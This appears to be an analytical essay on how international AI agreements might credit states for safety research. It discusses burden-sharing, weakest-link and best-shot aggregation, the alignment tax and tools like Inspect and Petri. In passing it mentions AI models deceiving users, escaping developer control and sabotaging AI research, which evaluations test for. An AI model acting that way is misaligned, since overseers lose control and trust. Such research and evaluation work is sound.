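# Crediting states for reducing AI risk in international burden-sharing

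## What it would mean to credit a state for reducing AI risk

Governments that negotiate an agreement on dangerous AI must decide how to divide the burdens it creates. They might give heavier duties to states whose frontier development (training and deploying the most capable AI systems of the day) endangers others more. To credit a state, the parties would recognise that its work had lowered the global risk from AI, and this recognition would affect what the state owes.

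Suppose developers in two states, A and B, train frontier models of about the same capability, and each state's models pose about the same danger to the rest of the world. State A also pays for safety research and publishes it. Its scientists might find a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, which developers in a dozen countries then build into their own systems. State B publishes no safety research. Does A owe less than B?

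Treating them alike seems unfair to A, and probably unwise, since the agreement then gives A no reason to keep publishing. But A's own models may be as dangerous as before. If one of them escapes its developer's control, A's papers won't help the people it harms unless the papers happened to address that failure. It matters whether "owe less" means bearing a smaller share of the common costs or being allowed to impose more risk on other people.

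Hardly anyone has written directly about crediting states for reducing AI risk. The closest work is on the economics of public goods, experience with carbon credits and defence spending targets, and formal models of AI races. Some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

### Who should carry the cost

Burden-sharing is how states divide the costs and duties of reducing a common risk. The best-known principle for it comes from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which governments agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every party took on some duties, such as reporting its emissions. Developed countries also agreed to adopt policies that limit emissions, and the richest of them agreed to help poorer countries with the cost.

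In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues trace the principle to developing nations' fear that limits on emissions would hold back their industrialisation. They see the same worry in AI, where poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their access to the technology.

The principle has two grounds. The first is contribution, which means that whoever caused more of the problem should do more about it. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate from a 2015 volume on the sociology of climate change that rich nations have used up more than three times their share of the atmosphere, while the poorest tenth of the world's people account for under 1 percent of carbon dioxide emissions. The second is capacity, which means that whoever has the money and technology to act should do more, regardless of blame.

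In climate policy, the countries that contributed most to the problem are mostly also those with the most capacity to address it, so it has been possible to leave open whether contribution or capacity justifies their share of the burden. The two would overlap in AI as well, since the states with frontier developers also have the computing power and the specialists. But emissions accumulate over a century, so responsibility for them depends heavily on past conduct, while the danger from AI lies mostly in systems that people are using now or are about to train. A charge based on contribution to AI risk would therefore depend on current conduct, and a state could raise or lower its charge within a year or two.

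Why the parties think A owes something matters a good deal for credits. If A owes something because it endangers others, the parties have to decide whether the danger its research removes should be subtracted from the danger it creates. If A owes something because it is able to help, they don't need to settle that. Publishing research does not make A less able to help. The research is a form of help, so the only question is how much of A's share it covers.

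### Safety knowledge as a global public good

The case for giving A any credit rests on the claim that its research is a global public good, meaning that it benefits all countries, one country's use leaves no less for the others, and no country can be excluded. Economists sort goods by the last two properties, and Blomquist and colleagues give an international example of each combination. An oil reserve that crosses a border is a private good, because each barrel goes to one buyer and the owners can refuse to sell. Ocean fish stocks shrink with use, but it is hard to keep anyone from fishing them. Satellite networks can serve many users at once, but their operators can refuse service. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods, because one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's and no country can be excluded.

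Public goods such as AI safety tend to be undersupplied. A developer that makes its models safer bears the whole cost but captures only a small part of the benefit, and a state can wait for other states to pay. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government that expects its competitor to spend on offensive AI will be reluctant to spend on safety. A credit would give the supplier some of the benefit that otherwise goes to everyone else.

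Safety knowledge fits the definition fairly well. When A's scientists publish their method for detecting deception, a developer in B can use it and A still has it. Patents and secrecy can hold such knowledge back for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect it to spread eventually because the field is used to open preprints and open-source code. The danger also crosses borders, as participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have argued. Those who met in Venice in September 2024 included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In a statement that Gardels reprints at length in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they argued that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good, and they asked for safety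 funds that would grow to a third of AI research and development.

"AI safety" here refers both to the shared goal of a world in which AI systems do not cause catastrophes and to the tools (methods, tests and standards) that help bring it about. Blomquist and colleagues keep these apart, and point out that a state can withhold many of the tools. A state can supply only tools. Whether a tool lowers the risk depends on how far the developers who create the risk use it, and on how national efforts combine (they might add up, or the least safe state might set the level for all, or the best single effort might). So when A publishes a paper, it has supplied something useful, possibly very useful, but nobody can yet say whether it has reduced the risk.

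Some tools for reducing AI risk also make AI systems more powerful. Interpretability research, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, can help the people who oversee AI, but it can equally help someone build a riskier application. Blomquist and colleagues consider incident response protocols and shutdown mechanisms fairly separable from capabilities, but not technical alignment research.

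A crediting system could weaken accountability. If safety is a good that everyone shares, providing it can come to seem like everyone's job, which takes pressure off the few developers and states that could do the most harm. Credits could make this worse by letting the source of a hazard appear in the accounts as a benefactor. A leading state may also gain enough from safety research to pay for it whatever others do, in which case crediting the research would not lead to any more of it. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member a "privileged group".

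### Offset, payment in kind or reward

People who say that a state "should get credit" for its safety work can mean at least three things. They may mean an offset, which the parties subtract from the risk they attribute to the state. They may mean a contribution in kind, where the work counts towards the state's share of a common effort, much as a member of a joint scientific project might deliver equipment instead of cash. Or they may mean a reward, such as votes in the governing body or access to something valuable, that leaves the state's duties unchanged. The Venice statement suggests a similar incentive, though for compliance rather than research, by making access to markets conditional on meeting global standards.

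An example with invented numbers shows how much these differ. Suppose assessors put the risk from A's frontier development at 100 units. Under the agreement, a state above 80 units must postpone its largest training runs until it is below that limit. Each state also pays dues of $10 million per unit to a shared safety programme. A spends $300 million on open safety tools, which the assessors estimate lower the risk from *other* countries' systems by 30 units.

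| How the parties treat A's tools | Risk charged to A | Must A hold back its training? | Dues A still pays | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 100 | Yes | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Offset | 70 | No | $700 million | Nothing |
| Payment in kind, at cost | 100 | Yes | $700 million | Nothing |
| Reward | 100 | Yes | $1 billion | An extra vote |

A's bill is $700 million under either the offset or the payment in kind, but the difference for A's neighbours is large. With the offset, A's developers carry on training at 100 units and could go up to 110 before the net figure reached the line. With payment in kind, they have to stop training until they have reduced the risk.

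Suppose the estimate was wrong and hardly any developer abroad uses the tools. Under the offset, A has been 20 units over the ceiling with almost no reduction in risk abroad to make up for it, and the accounts have left out the extra risk to the world. Under payment in kind, the shared programme has in effect wasted $300 million on research that hardly anyone uses, but A still held back its training. Under the reward, A has a vote it did not earn.

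The three also require different information. To grant an offset, the assessors must express A's hazard and A's contribution in the same unit of risk and estimate both fairly accurately. Payment in kind requires only a price, but if the price is what A spent, A can raise it by spending more on work of little use. For a reward, the parties need only a rough judgement that A did more than most.

The offset rests on the first ground for differentiated duties, contribution to the problem, because it treats A's research as a deduction from the danger A creates. Payment in kind rests on capacity to act. A reward needs neither ground, so it can go to states that owe little or nothing. For example, a country with no frontier developers but an excellent institute for testing models would gain nothing from an offset unless it could sell it to a state like A, and would gain little more from a deduction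 from its small dues. It might gain a lot from a vote or from early access to other countries' test results.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No treaty assigns states duties according to their contribution to AI risk, so a credit currently has nothing to reduce. A proposal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres might lead to such a treaty. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.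 The common methods matter most for credits, because without them nobody can calculate a state's duty or how much to reduce it. The framework is still only a proposal, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes.

Any such arrangement would mean little without the United States and China, and President Donald Trump has publicly rejected working with China on AI. On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

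The two governments' actions are less one-sided. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held talks on AI in September, and the two leaders agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The American side wants the channel to carry prompt warnings of serious incidents. In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

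Most recently, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" would mean. The same day, Trump spoke out against strong regulation of superintelligence. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The tone was warmer than in September, but a warning channel and undefined guardrails still fall far short of a schedule of duties that a credit could reduce.

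Trump refused out of worry that the leading state would give away its lead by opening up. Publishing safety research is a form of opening up, at least where the research also makes systems more capable. A credit would therefore change the mind of a government that thinks this way only if it were worth more to that government than the lead it expects to lose. An extra vote probably isn't worth that much, but the offset might be, because it is the only one of the three that lets the leading state keep training.

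## How the efforts of states combine into global risk

With an offset, a state makes up for danger it creates at home by removing danger somewhere else. This works only if removing a unit of danger in one country lowers global risk as much as adding a unit in another raises it. That is sometimes true, but a government can also spend heavily and well on safety without making the world any safer, because some other country's effort sets the level for everyone. The aggregation rule, which is how separate national efforts combine into one global level of safety or risk, determines which case applies.

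### Sums, minimums and maximums

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described three such rules in 1983. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the safety efforts of n states, and S the level of safety they all end up with.

- Under the additive rule, S = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.
- Under the weakest-link rule, S = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).
- Under the best-shot rule, S = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds the dike along their own shore. When the sea rises, it comes over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so a tall dike on one farm does not protect even its owner. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with city walls. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders. If the wall is uneven, its strength depends on its height at the lowest point. If a city has several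 walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

A state's credit should depend on how much S rises when that state adds one unit of effort and the others' efforts stay the same. Under the additive rule, S rises by one unit whichever state acts. Under the weakest-link rule, S rises by one unit for each unit the least safe state adds, until that state catches up with the next, and extra effort by any other state adds nothing. If two states tie for last place, neither can raise S alone. Under the best-shot rule, each extra unit from the leader raises S by one unit, while a state further back raises S only if it overtakes the leader, and only by the amount of its lead.

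Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argue that such extremes are uncommon among real cross-border problems and that milder versions fit better. With a weaker-link good, every contribution adds to the benefit but the smallest has the most effect, while with a better-shot good the largest has the most effect. In their example, one of two countries has contributed one unit and the other nothing. If the good is weaker-link, a unit from the country that has contributed nothing raises each country's benefit by 2, and a second unit from the other country raises it by only 1. If the good is better-shot, the same contributions raise it by 2 and 3. Arce and Sandler classify protection against computer viruses as a weaker-link good and vaccine development as a better-shot one, since the world gained from having both the Salk and the Sabin polio vaccines.

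There are two common ways to write the intermediate cases down. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and multiplies each by a weight:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

One more unit of effort from a state then adds the weight for that state's rank to the total. If every weight is one, this is the additive rule. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the rest have a weight of zero, it is the weakest-link rule.

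Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with a formula that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

S = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is a fixed weight for a state, and ρ sets how well one state's effort substitutes for another's. The value of a small extra effort by state i is the derivative of S with respect to xᵢ, which is βᵢ(S/xᵢ)^(1−ρ). When ρ is 1, the exponent is zero and this value equals the state's fixed weight. When ρ is below 1, the value is higher for states that do little, and the formula approaches the weakest-link rule as ρ falls towards minus infinity. When ρ is above 1, the value is higher for states that do a lot, and the formula approaches the best-shot rule as ρ grows.

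In this example, three states make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and each in turn adds one unit. The CES rows use a weight of one for every state.

| Rule | Starting level S | Gain if the state at 2 adds a unit | Gain if the state at 5 adds a unit | Gain if the state at 9 adds a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CES, ρ = −1 (weaker-link) | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Additive | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
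| CES, ρ = 2 (better-shot) | 10.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Levels can't be compared across rows, but the gains within a row show how an assessor would have to divide the credit. For the same unit of work, the state at 2 earns about nineteen times as much credit as the state at 9 in the weaker-link row, and a bit over a quarter as much in the better-shot row. An agreement that uses the wrong rule for combining efforts will therefore credit the wrong states, even if it measures their work carefully.

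The dike example has a flaw that matters for AI. Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander can build a dike around the whole of their own plot, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island split in half between two people, this takes three side-lengths of dike, and the neighbour, who can use the inner wall, needs only two more. Going it alone is wasteful, since a joint sea wall would take four side-lengths instead of five, but it works. Governments can also protect themselves from some AI hazards, for example by hardening their own power grids against AI-run hacking. They can't shut out an engineered pandemic, and probably can't shut out an AI system that has copied itself onto computers around the world. The weakest-link rule applies only to hazards like these, from which a state can't protect itself alone.

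### When one failure is enough

Many people who worry about catastrophic AI think that a single failure anywhere could be a disaster for everyone. Models of AI races often assume this. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, the catastrophe from one developer's misaligned AGI (an artificial general intelligence that does not pursue what its makers intended) harms all the players, whether they won or lost the race. This assumption does not imply the weakest-link rule, under which the least careful state sets the risk.

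Suppose that state i has a probability pᵢ of causing a global catastrophe over some period, and that failures are independent, so that a failure in one state makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The world comes through only if every state avoids failure:

P(survival) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Define the hazard of state i as hᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ). Then

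−ln P(survival) = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

The hazards from different states add up exactly, even though a single failure is enough to cause a global catastrophe. Removing a unit of hazard in one state therefore fully offsets adding a unit in another.

Suppose states A, B and C have catastrophe probabilities of 10%, 5% and 1%. If failures are independent, the chance that all three avoid failure is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 84.6%, which leaves a global risk of 15.4%. Now suppose A's developers train a more dangerous system and A's probability rises to 12%. The table compares the outcomes under independence and under the weakest-link rule, where the global risk equals that of the least safe state.

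| Situation | A | B | C | Global risk, independent failures | Global risk, weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 5% | 1% | 15.4% | 10% |
| A becomes more dangerous | 12% | 5% | 1% | 17.2% | 12% |
| A also helps B | 12% | 2.8% | 1% | 15.4% | 12% |
| A makes B and C perfectly safe | 12% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

With independent failures, A can restore global risk to its original level by helping B. A's hazard rose by 0.022 (from 0.105 to 0.128), so B's must fall by the same amount, from 0.051 to 0.029, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.8%. Under the weakest-link rule, nothing A does for B or C lowers global risk. Even if A removed all the risk from both, global risk would stay at 12%, above its original level.

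Even in the additive case, A can never offset more hazard than exists elsewhere. It could not have compensated by helping C, because C's entire hazard is only 0.010, less than half of what A added. If A made B and C perfectly safe, its own risk could rise to 15.4% before the world was worse off than at the start, and all the remaining danger would then come from A.

It also matters that the assessors count in hazards rather than percentage points. In the example, using points causes only a small error, since A's probability rises by 2 points and B's must fall by 2.2 to offset it. The error becomes serious when the probabilities are larger. If A's rises from 50% to 60%, B's must fall from 20% to zero to bring global risk back to its original level. An assessor who traded points one for one would accept a fall of 10 points, half the necessary reduction.

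### What correlated failures change

In the example, the global risk is 15.4% if failures are independent and 10% under the weakest-link rule, although the three national probabilities are the same in both cases. The difference comes from how often the failures coincide.

Suppose each state holds a copy of the same dangerous model, and thieves of unknown skill try to steal it. Any thieves who could get past C's security could also get past B's, and any who could get past B's could get past A's. B and C then fail only when A fails too, so the chance that at least one state fails is A's 10%, and improving security in B or C doesn't reduce it. This weakest-link rule assumes both that one failure is enough to cause the harm and that the failures are nested in this way. At the other extreme, if no two states ever fail in the same period, the chance that at least one fails is the sum of their individual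 probabilities, 16%.

For given national probabilities, correlation lowers the global risk but leaves less room for offsets. If B's failures mostly happen when A fails anyway, preventing them does little to reduce global risk.

Partial correlation probably fits AI better than either extreme, since developers in different countries use similar methods and often the same software. Suppose developers in all three states build on one open-weight model (a model whose trained parameters anyone can download), and there is a 1% chance that a hidden flaw in it triggers a catastrophe wherever the model is running. This flaw accounts for all of C's risk and part of A's and B's. The global risk is now 13.6%, but an assessor who adds up the three national hazards counts the flaw three times and still gets 15.4%.

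If A removes the flaw only from its own systems, A's probability falls from 10% to about 9.1%, but the global risk stays at 13.6% because the flaw remains in B and C. If A publishes the fix and the other two install it, the global risk falls to 12.8%. Shared causes of failure therefore make a repair less valuable to the world if it stays domestic and more valuable if developers abroad adopt it.

All this applies to catastrophes that can happen only once. The calculation is easier for harms that can recur, because expected losses add up even when states' failures are correlated. A state with a 10% chance of causing a $10 billion cyber incident adds $1 billion to the world's expected losses. A government may still care about the correlation if it is especially worried about several incidents happening at once.

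Defences follow the same logic in reverse, since one success is enough. Suppose three states each publish a tool for detecting tampered AI models, the tools miss 10%, 30% and 50% of attacks, and developers run all three. If the weaker tools catch only attacks that the best one also catches, 10% still get through. Under this best-shot rule, the worst tool adds nothing, and would still add nothing if its miss rate fell from 50% to 20%. But if the tools miss attacks independently, only 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 1.5%, get past all three. Without the worst tool it would be 3%, so that tool halves the remaining risk. It would score the same in a stand-alone test in both cases, so to set the credit, an assessor has to know which attacks it catches that the others miss.

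### How much states contribute on their own

The rule also affects how much safety states provide when nobody coordinates them. In Varian's model, each party places some value on the system working and has a cost per unit of effort. Under the additive rule, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does everything. It adds effort until another unit isn't worth the cost, and by then no other party would gain from adding more, so the others free-ride. The best-shot rule has the same outcome. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level, and the rest match it because any extra effort would be wasted.

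When parties value reliability equally but differ in their costs, adding more of them makes the system more reliable under the additive rule, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with very low costs. It makes the system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group is also more likely to include a party with very high costs. The gain under the additive rule doesn't carry over to AI hazards that add up, because a new state with frontier developers brings a hazard of its own. Varian considers efforts to protect a common system, which a newcomer doesn't harm by joining.

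Varian also asks which legal rule would produce the right amount of effort. Under the additive rule, it is enough to make the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost liable for the others' losses. This does not work under the weakest-link rule, because everyone has to make an effort and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to. A negligence rule, which sets a standard of care and holds liable only those who fall short of it, does work there. For an AI agreement, this suggests a minimum standard that every state must meet, at least for weakest-link hazards.

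Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987; journal version 1989) tested all three rules in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. When players moved in turn and could see earlier moves, the results strongly confirmed the theory under every rule. When players submitted sealed bids at the same time, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

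*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book by the economist David Levine, gives dollar figures for the best-shot game. Two players could each contribute $0, $1.64, $3.28, $4.10 or $6.50. Only the larger contribution counted, and it paid *both* players $0, $1.95, $3.70, $4.50 or $6.60 respectively. A player who expects nothing from the other does best by contributing $3.28, for a profit of 42 cents. If the other has already contributed something, a player does best by contributing nothing. The first player should therefore contribute nothing and leave the second to pay the $3.28, which is more or less what happened.

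The first player earned $3.70 and the second $0.42, a total of $4.12 after costs from a contribution of $3.28. A contribution of $6.50 would have left them $6.70 in total. So under the best-shot rule, the lone provider contributes far too little. Extra credit for the best provider could correct this, but credit for anyone else would be wasted.

Prasnikar and Roth ran a variant in 1992 in which players kept the same position for all ten rounds. When everyone knew that the payoffs were the same for both players, first movers contributed nothing in the last eight rounds. When players knew only their own payoffs, most pairs still ended up with one contributor, but the contributor was the first mover in more than half of these pairs. Governments rarely know what safety research is worth to their rivals, so theory may be a poor guide to which state will pay for it.

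Weakest-link goods raise a different problem, coordination. Cornes and Hartley show that any common level of effort, from zero up to the level preferred by the least keen state, can be an equilibrium. If each state expects the others to do nothing, doing nothing is its best reply. Hirshleifer thought it reasonable to expect states to settle on the highest of these levels, since they all prefer it, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this. States may also not know how much effort is enough, a complication that is very relevant to AI. In the experiment in *All It Takes Is One* (2021), uncertainty about the threshold did not affect contributions under the additive rule, but it was particularly harmful under the weakest-link rule, where the others cannot make up for one low contribution. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success.

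### Helping the weakest contributor

Under the weakest-link rule, a state that is already safer than the rest can reduce global risk only by helping the least safe state. Vicary and Sandler (2002) worked out the theory, and Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007) restate and test it in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*. Suppose a rich and a poor country would each like to spend a share α of its wealth on the public good. The poor country's budget then sets the level for both, and the rich country has money left over that it can't usefully spend on the good at home. If it gives some of this to the poor country, the poor country spends part of the gift on the good, the rich country matches the increase, and both end up safer. In the version that Lei and colleagues use, the rich country keeps giving until the poor one holds α/(1 + α) of their combined wealth, which is 40% when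 α is two thirds. If the poor country already holds more than that share, the rich one gives nothing.

The gift is purely self-interested, so a state might make it without any credit. But this holds only if the gap between the two is wide enough, and a credit could matter when the gap is slightly too small.

The donor can hand over cash or pay for the other country's safety directly. Over a range of conditions theory predicts that the choice makes no difference, although Vicary and Sandler found that cash can leave both sides better off when they are equally efficient. Lei and colleagues put this to 140 students in New Zealand, in fixed pairs over 30 rounds. Each pair had 10 tokens to start a round with, split either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The predicted level of the public good was 3 in every case. Over the last 20 rounds, the actual averages were:

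| Split between rich and poor | Cash gifts | Direct payment for the good |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 to 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 to 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

When the wealth gap between players was large, poor players who received cash kept too much of it to spend on themselves, and paying directly for their contributions prevented this. When the gap was small, cash helped the two sides match their contributions, so less was wasted. If this carries over to AI, a leading state should help a newcomer with tools, engineers and testing, but should be less sure of that approach with a near-equal. However, an experiment with pairs of students exchanging tokens is weak evidence for how governments behave, and no government will give its main rival cash for safety work.

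A state can also help others by providing a cheaper way to make AI safe. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest‐link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) finds that when players do not know each other's costs, lowering even one player's costs benefits everyone. Under the weakest-link rule, states could therefore receive some credit for public tools, as long as those tools reach the states whose low effort limits global safety.

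### Which AI risks follow which rule

Blomquist and colleagues make a first attempt to sort AI safety work by how states' efforts combine. They class joint development of safety assessment standards as aggregate effort, which is roughly the additive rule, and compare it to regulating ozone-depleting chemicals. They class basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction as weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They treat fundamental advances in areas such as robustness or formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, as single best shots.

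Blomquist and colleagues' reason for the weakest-link label shows only that one failure is enough to cause global harm. If accidents have separate causes in separate countries, the risks add up, and safer practices in a large developer state help the world even if another state's practices are worse. Blomquist and colleagues compare AI to disease, but countries' efforts against disease combine in more than one way. New outbreaks arise separately in many places, and each one that a country prevents lowers the world's risk, but eradication fails if even one country still has the virus. Accidents in training and deploying AI look more like outbreaks.

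The weakest-link rule fits best where somebody seeks out the weakest point. Thieves who want a model will go for the least protected copy, and developers who want to avoid safety rules may move to wherever the rules are loosest. Blomquist and colleagues call this move "regulatory flight" and discuss it under aggregate effort, but it also resembles weakest-link, because bans in nine countries achieve little if a developer can do the banned work in a tenth. Neither case fits the rule as strictly as the dike does. The best-guarded model may also be the most capable, and so the most attractive to steal, and a developer can't quickly move a giant data centre across a border. Weaker-link probably describes both cases better, and it would leave more careful states some credit for their efforts.

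The additive rule doesn't really fit the writing of standards, because one good standard is enough and nine mediocre ones on top of it don't help. The rule fits emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, which do add up. How states' compliance with a standard combines depends on the hazard the standard is meant to control. A state that drafts an excellent testing protocol and a state that makes its developers follow it have contributed different things, and it would make little sense to add the two together.

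The best-shot label fits a breakthrough in formal verification, at least for the discovery itself. Better-shot seems more accurate for most other safety research, for the same reason as with the polio vaccines and the detection tools. A second method that is worse on average may still catch failures that the first one misses. Both labels cover only the supply of knowledge. The hazard falls where developers use that knowledge, and there the sum or the minimum applies again.

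The mapping omits cases in which the most advanced developer sets the risk for everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms in which the chance of disaster depends on how far the leader's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which stands for things like the state of alignment research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If contributing means holding back, this is the weakest-link rule, with the leader as the least restrained party. As long as the follower stays behind, pausing lowers the risk only when the leader does it. Open release of dangerous models works in much the same way, because people who want to misuse AI will pick the most capable model they can download, whether or not other developers have released weaker ones.

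A state behind the frontier would therefore earn no credit for restraint under this rule, even if it gave up a lot. The leader's safety research is a harder case. In the model, the threshold rises at a fixed rate that neither firm can change. If a state *could* raise it, one unit of progress on safety would offset one unit of extra capability, because only the distance between capability and the threshold matters. Subtracting a credit for the research from the leader's charge would still count the same improvement twice, because the research lowers the risk in this case by making the leader's own systems safer, and a competent assessor would already have charged the leader with a lower hazard.

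## Public safety research and open alignment tools

Published safety research lowers risk only when the developers creating that risk apply the research correctly in their own systems. The government that paid for the research has little control over whether they do, since many of them are private companies abroad.

Let hⱼ be the hazard from developer j, on the same logarithmic scale as the national hazards earlier. Let e be the share of that hazard that a method removes when a developer uses it correctly, and uⱼ the extent, from 0 to 1, to which developer j does so. If hazards add up, the method lowers the global total by

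e × (u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ)

Discovery determines e and roughly follows the best-shot rule, because anyone can copy the best published method. Uptake determines the sum in brackets. If the most dangerous developer sets the risk for everyone, only that developer's uptake matters.

Suppose three developers, P, Q and R, have hazards of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. One method removes 90% of a developer's hazard, but R doesn't use it, so the total falls by 0.045. A weaker method removes only 50%, but all three use it, so the total falls by 0.05. Under the weakest-link rule, the weaker method halves the risk, while the stronger one doesn't reduce it at all because R's hazard is unchanged. When hazards are added together, the gap between the methods widens as more of the total comes from R. If R accounted for 0.09 of the same total, the stronger method would remove just 0.009.

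Developers can also adopt a tool and misuse it. BBQ tests language models for social bias using questions that give too little information for an answer, so that a biased model falls back on stereotypes. Its designers included a second set of questions, in which the text contains the answer, only for comparison. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) reports that developers including Google DeepMind have presented better scores on the comparison questions as progress on safety. An assessor who counted the developers using BBQ would record this as uptake, although it did nothing to reduce bias.

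### The alignment tax

The "alignment tax" is researchers' term for what a developer gives up by using a safety method. It may be extra computing, slower answers, weaker performance or a later release. Since most of the benefit goes to others, even a small tax can keep a developer from using the method.

Suppose P would accept a 12% rise in running costs for safety, Q 5% and R 2%. The table compares ways of improving on a method that halves a developer's hazard and raises its costs by 10%.

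| Method | Who uses it | Fall in risk if hazards add up | Fall in risk under the weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: removes 50%, costs 10% | P | 0.010 | 0 |
| New discovery: removes 90%, costs 10% | P | 0.018 | 0 |
| Original, made cheaper: removes 50%, costs 4% | P and Q | 0.025 | 0 |
| Original, made very cheap: removes 50%, costs 1% | P, Q and R | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Making the old method cheaper does more good here than discovering a much better one. This assumes that the most dangerous developer is also the least willing to pay, which seems likely, since a lack of concern for safety would explain both. If R were the most willing of the three to pay, the discovery would be worth more. Once everyone uses a method, lowering its cost further saves money but removes no more risk. Still, a state could do a lot of good by paying engineers to make existing methods fast, reliable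 and easy to install, and an assessor who counts papers would miss nearly all of it.

Some safety methods also improve a model's performance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers have a reason to adopt such a method even if they don't care about public safety, because it makes their product better. But the same improvement may make the product more dangerous, so fast adoption is not always a good sign.

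### What public money and open tools have achieved

The Alignment Project is probably the largest recent public effort with published figures. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the fund in 2025. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that £27 million would support 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, and other supporters include Anthropic, Microsoft and an Australian government department. Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so money was a constraint.

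The government also promised a second round for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A scheme that credited announced funding would have credited the UK too early. The grants already awarded are less than a year old, so it is too soon to say whether any developer will use the results. Several frontier developers helped to fund the research and will presumably read it, but that alone would not show that they use it.

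There is better evidence of use for Inspect, software for testing AI models that the UK AI Security Institute made public in May 2024. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 240 contributors and a companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too. The safety organisation Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, but *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that it dropped that framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. The switch saved Apollo development work, because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves".

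Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, addresses the source of the danger more directly. One AI model runs the model being tested through scenarios, and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other developers and governments can trust the results.

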